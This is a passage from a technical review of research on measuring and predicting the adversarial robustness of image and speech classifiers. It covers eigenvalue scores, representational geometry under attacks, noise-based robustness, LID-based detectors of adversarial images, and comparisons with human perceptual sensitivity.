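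They use these products to predict that DenseNet121 is the least robust, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. This order depends on the trained weights. If every weight matrix had a largest singular value of 1, the formulas would give 1 for VGG16, about 2,000 for ResNet18, 160 million for the transformer and 3 × 10¹⁷ for DenseNet121, so VGG16 should be the most robust. Even with the trained weights, the products are upper bounds, which may be loose by very different amounts for different networks.

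VGG16 was the most robust network in the main comparison, on CIFAR-10, after adversarial training with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified images on which each attack succeeded.

| Network | Mean λ_max | Mean 1/λ_max | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
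| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 54.6% | 94.8% |

The mean of 1/λ_max ranks the four networks in the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack, though a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing so. The mean of λ_max swaps ResNet18 and the transformer. Neither mean matches the ranking under PGD, where the transformer was the easiest to fool. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had trained against a different attack. That seems like a reason to keep them, since an attack the network has not trained against is usually the more informative test.

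The Carlini–Wagner attack was also weak. It failed on most images for three of the four networks even though it had no fixed limit on distance, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. It ran for only 20 steps, so many of these failures may be poor evidence of where the boundary lies.

Zhang and colleagues describe the correlation between their score and adversarial vulnerability as strong. They report correlation coefficients from 0.80 to 0.95, but these compare 1/λ_max with a measure based on gradient size, image by image, and do not involve attacks.

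λ_max predicted robustness less well in comparisons between datasets. The ResNet18 trained on chest X-rays had a mean λ_max of 5.95, against 1.11 for the one trained on ImageNet, so it should have been easier to attack. But the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 37% of the X-rays and 95% of the ImageNet photographs.

### The score after rescaling

Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the eigenvalue score enormously:

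| Weights in the two-class example | Probability of predicted class | λ_max | 1/λ_max | Lead divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.04) | 0.512 | 0.0006 | 1,600 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | 0.993 | 0.166 | 6 | 1 |
| (30, 40) | almost 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |

All three classifiers make the same decisions, but the most confident one scores best, the very hesitant one second, and the one in between worst.

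Zhang and colleagues do not control for the dependence on confidence. They count it as an advantage because, they argue, a confident prediction marks a stable region. Some of their results suggest that confidence has a large effect. They describe the output of a ResNet18 on MNIST as very certain, and the mean of 1/λ_max there was 24,511, compared with 186 for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. They treat MNIST as an outlier.

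Averaging the reciprocals makes the problem worse, because a few images can determine the result. If λ_max is 1 at one image and 0.00001 at another, the mean of 1/λ_max is about 50,000. VGG16's figure of 97,686 could therefore come largely from the images it classified with the highest confidence.

The gradient of the loss also shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so a measure built on it would tend to agree with the eigenvalue score even if neither tracked robustness.

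A fairer comparison would divide each network's logits by a constant before computing the eigenvalues, with the constants chosen so that all the networks are equally confident on average. RobustBench would be a good place to try this because its networks already have AutoAttack results. Zhang and colleagues plan to apply their score to RobustBench models.

The score does change with adversarial training. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the mean λ_max from 2.38 to 0.82, and the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 94% to 30%. The same training helped much less against PGD, which still succeeded in 87% of attacks.

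### How far an attack moves the representations

Another approach is to attack the network and measure how far its hidden activations move. This doesn't remove the need to run attacks, but Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) argue in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* that it shows something robust accuracy misses.

They trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Three saw only unaltered images. The other 45 used adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks, at five perturbation limits and from three random starts each. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, the attacks add

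- ε × sign(g), which is FGSM
- ε × g/‖g‖₂, which they call the l2 attack
- ε × g/‖g‖∞, which they call the l∞ attack.

They recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 1,000 test images before and after each attack, and placed them in a three-dimensional map with M-PHATE, a method designed to preserve both the neighbourhoods and the overall arrangement of the data. Their first measure is displacement, the average distance an image moves divided by the median distance between two unaltered images. The second is neighbourhood recovery, the share of attacked images whose unaltered version is still among their ten nearest unaltered images. They also used a statistical test to compare the attacked and unaltered points as whole groups. Multiplying all the distances in a map by a constant would not change any of these results.

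When each network was tested on the attack it had trained on, the l∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. The geometric measures, averaged over all three attacks, ranked them last among the defended networks at perturbation limits of 8/255 and above, and ranked the FGSM-trained networks first. Ismalej and colleagues present this as a case where accuracy and geometry rank the same defences in opposite ways.

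The disagreement mostly disappears if every network faces the same attack. These are the accuracies at their second-largest limit, which is 16/255 for FGSM and the l∞ attack and an l2 length of 1 for the l2 attack:

| Training | Under FGSM | Under l2 attack | Under l∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
| FGSM | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| l2 attack | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
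| l∞ attack | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |

In every column, the l∞-trained networks are the least accurate of the defended ones, which matches their geometric ranking. They looked best only because they were tested on the attack used to train them, which is mild. This attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so the most sensitive pixel changes by the full limit and the others change by less. Its perturbations had an average l2 length of 0.32, compared with 1.33 for FGSM at the same limit. Ismalej and colleagues note this difference in difficulty and suggest that future work match the attacks by perturbation size.

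It also affects their claim that a defended network can stay accurate while its representations drift. The high accuracy was measured under the attack the network was trained on, but the large drift is an average over all three attacks. In the original activations, without the three-dimensional map, the l∞ attack moved the representations of the l∞-trained networks by 7% of the median distance at this limit, and FGSM moved those of the FGSM-trained networks by 15%. So the networks that were more accurate under the attack they were trained on also drifted less under it.

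Accuracy and displacement still measure different things. Under FGSM at the largest limit, l∞ training improved accuracy only a quarter as much as FGSM training did, but reduced displacement more than half as much. This is possible because accuracy depends on whether a representation crosses the decision boundary, not just on how far it moves.

Neighbourhood recovery shows the same gap between geometry and accuracy. Under FGSM at 16/255, the undefended networks classified only 30% of the perturbed images correctly, yet for about 87% of them the unaltered version was still among the ten nearest original images in activation space. Most perturbed images stayed close to their originals but ended up on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

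The networks are small and all the attacks take a single step, so the study doesn't show whether the geometry would predict the outcome of a stronger attack.

### Robust networks with different geometry

A single geometric score could predict robustness only if robust networks also had similar geometry. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) found two kinds of robust network whose geometry differs. One was a ResNet50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with an l∞ limit of 4/255. The other was VOneResNet50, which had no adversarial training. Its first layers are modelled on the primary visual cortex of primates and add random noise, so the same image produces a slightly different response each time.

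For each of 100 images, they generated 50 perturbed versions and followed the resulting cloud of points through the layers. They measured the cloud's width as R√D, where R is its radius and D its dimension, both defined so that they determine how easily a linear classifier can separate one cloud from another. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the width stayed roughly constant through the adversarially trained network but grew in both the ordinary ResNet50 and VOneResNet50.

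The noisy network resists attacks in another way. Its responses to an unaltered image already form a cloud, and its responses to slightly perturbed versions stay inside that cloud. Suppose that a unit's noise has a standard deviation of 1. If an attack shifts the unit's average response by 0.1, the best possible guess about whether the image was perturbed, based on a single response, is right 52% of the time. If the shift is 4, the best guess is right 98% of the time. Dapello and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish responses to unaltered and attacked images at the noisy layer, and found that the two clouds overlapped much more for weak attacks than for strong ones.

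More noise hides larger perturbations but also makes the classes harder to separate. In a series of CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy on unaltered images fell as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level.

Their speech-recognition networks show more clearly why a general score is difficult. The networks identify one of 793 words and add noise to a simulated response of the inner ear. Networks trained with noise were more robust than ordinary ones even when the researchers switched the noise off for testing, and the clouds of perturbed sounds then looked much like those in an adversarially trained network. Testing with the noise on made the networks more robust still, but also made the clouds much harder to separate in the late layers. A score that was higher for well-separated clouds would have ranked these two conditions in the wrong order.

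The accuracy gain without noise is also evidence that gradient masking isn't the whole explanation, because the attacker then has exact gradients. When the noise was on, the attack averaged several gradients at each step. But most of the image tests used l∞ limits of at most 1/255, well below the standard limit, so these networks are robust in a weaker sense than those on RobustBench.

One of their measures, capacity in the last hidden layer, did predict accuracy for all the image networks and attack strengths they compared. Capacity is the largest number of classes per feature that a linear classifier could separate. Calculating it requires the representations of attacked images, though, so researchers have to run the attack first.

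### Detecting adversarial inputs

Geometric measurements might also help classify inputs instead of networks. Zhao and colleagues trained a second classifier to detect adversarial images from the eigenvalues of the input metric, and reported that it distinguished many kinds of attack.

The two-class example suggests why this can work and how it can fail. The top eigenvalue peaks at the boundary, so an attack that stops just past it leaves the image where the eigenvalue is conspicuously large. If the attacker moves the image twice as far, into what Walter and colleagues call an uncanny valley, the eigenvalue is as small as it was at the start, and a detector that uses only the eigenvalue can't distinguish this image from the original. Zhao and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner had bypassed earlier detectors by changing the objective of the attack.

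Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, based a detector on the distances from an image's representation to its k nearest neighbours, r₁ to rₖ. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is approximately

LID = −1 / average of log(rᵢ/rₖ)

The estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality is 1.7 for a point whose neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 8.5 for one whose neighbours are at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. Natural images should lie near a surface of low dimension. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push the image off that surface, to a place where its neighbours are all at similar distances and the estimate is high.

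Ma and colleagues computed the LID at several layers, using random batches of as few as 100 images and 20 neighbours, and trained a classifier on these values to detect adversarial images. They included images with random noise among the normal examples so that the detector would learn to tell adversarial changes from noise. The detector generally did better than earlier ones on five attacks and three datasets, and the difference in LID between normal and adversarial images grew in deeper layers. They used the attacks with default settings, left variations in attack confidence to future work, and presented the detector as a proof of concept rather than a defence.

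The LID detector's performance depended on the confidence of the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues re-tested it in 2018 as one of nine defences and found that it missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attack made no attempt to evade it. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% at an l∞ limit of 8/255. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) also varied the confidence of the attack, and separately tested LID on adversarial examples made on a different network, where it was ineffective. An attacker who adapts to the detector could do more than either test allowed, by searching for a misclassified image whose neighbour distances look normal.

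### Comparison with human sensitivity

A network must be sensitive to some changes in its input to classify anything. Adversarial perturbations are troubling because people hardly notice them. Some researchers have therefore compared a model's most sensitive directions with human perception, which a score based only on eigenvalue size doesn't account for.

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino and colleagues (2017) computed the Fisher matrix's eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues for several models of vision. These are the image changes that each model predicts will be most and least noticeable. They then measured how strong each change had to be before people could see it. Early layers of VGG16 matched human sensitivity better than later ones, but simple models of early visual processing, fitted to people's ratings of distorted images, matched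 it substantially better than any combination of VGG16 layers.

Rescaling a layer's activations does not affect this comparison, because multiplying a matrix by a constant does not change its eigenvectors. However, the comparison concerns hidden layers and visibility, and Berardino and colleagues did not test whether the models with more human-like sensitivity were harder to attack.

Feather and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, compare many models at once by finding a pair of distortions of a given image on which the models' relative sensitivities differ most. The method revealed differences between deep networks due to both architecture and type of training. They suggest showing such distortions to people to learn which models are closest to human perception. Using the result as a robustness score would still require checking it against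 attacks, because two networks can share their most sensitive direction and have decision boundaries at very different distances along it.
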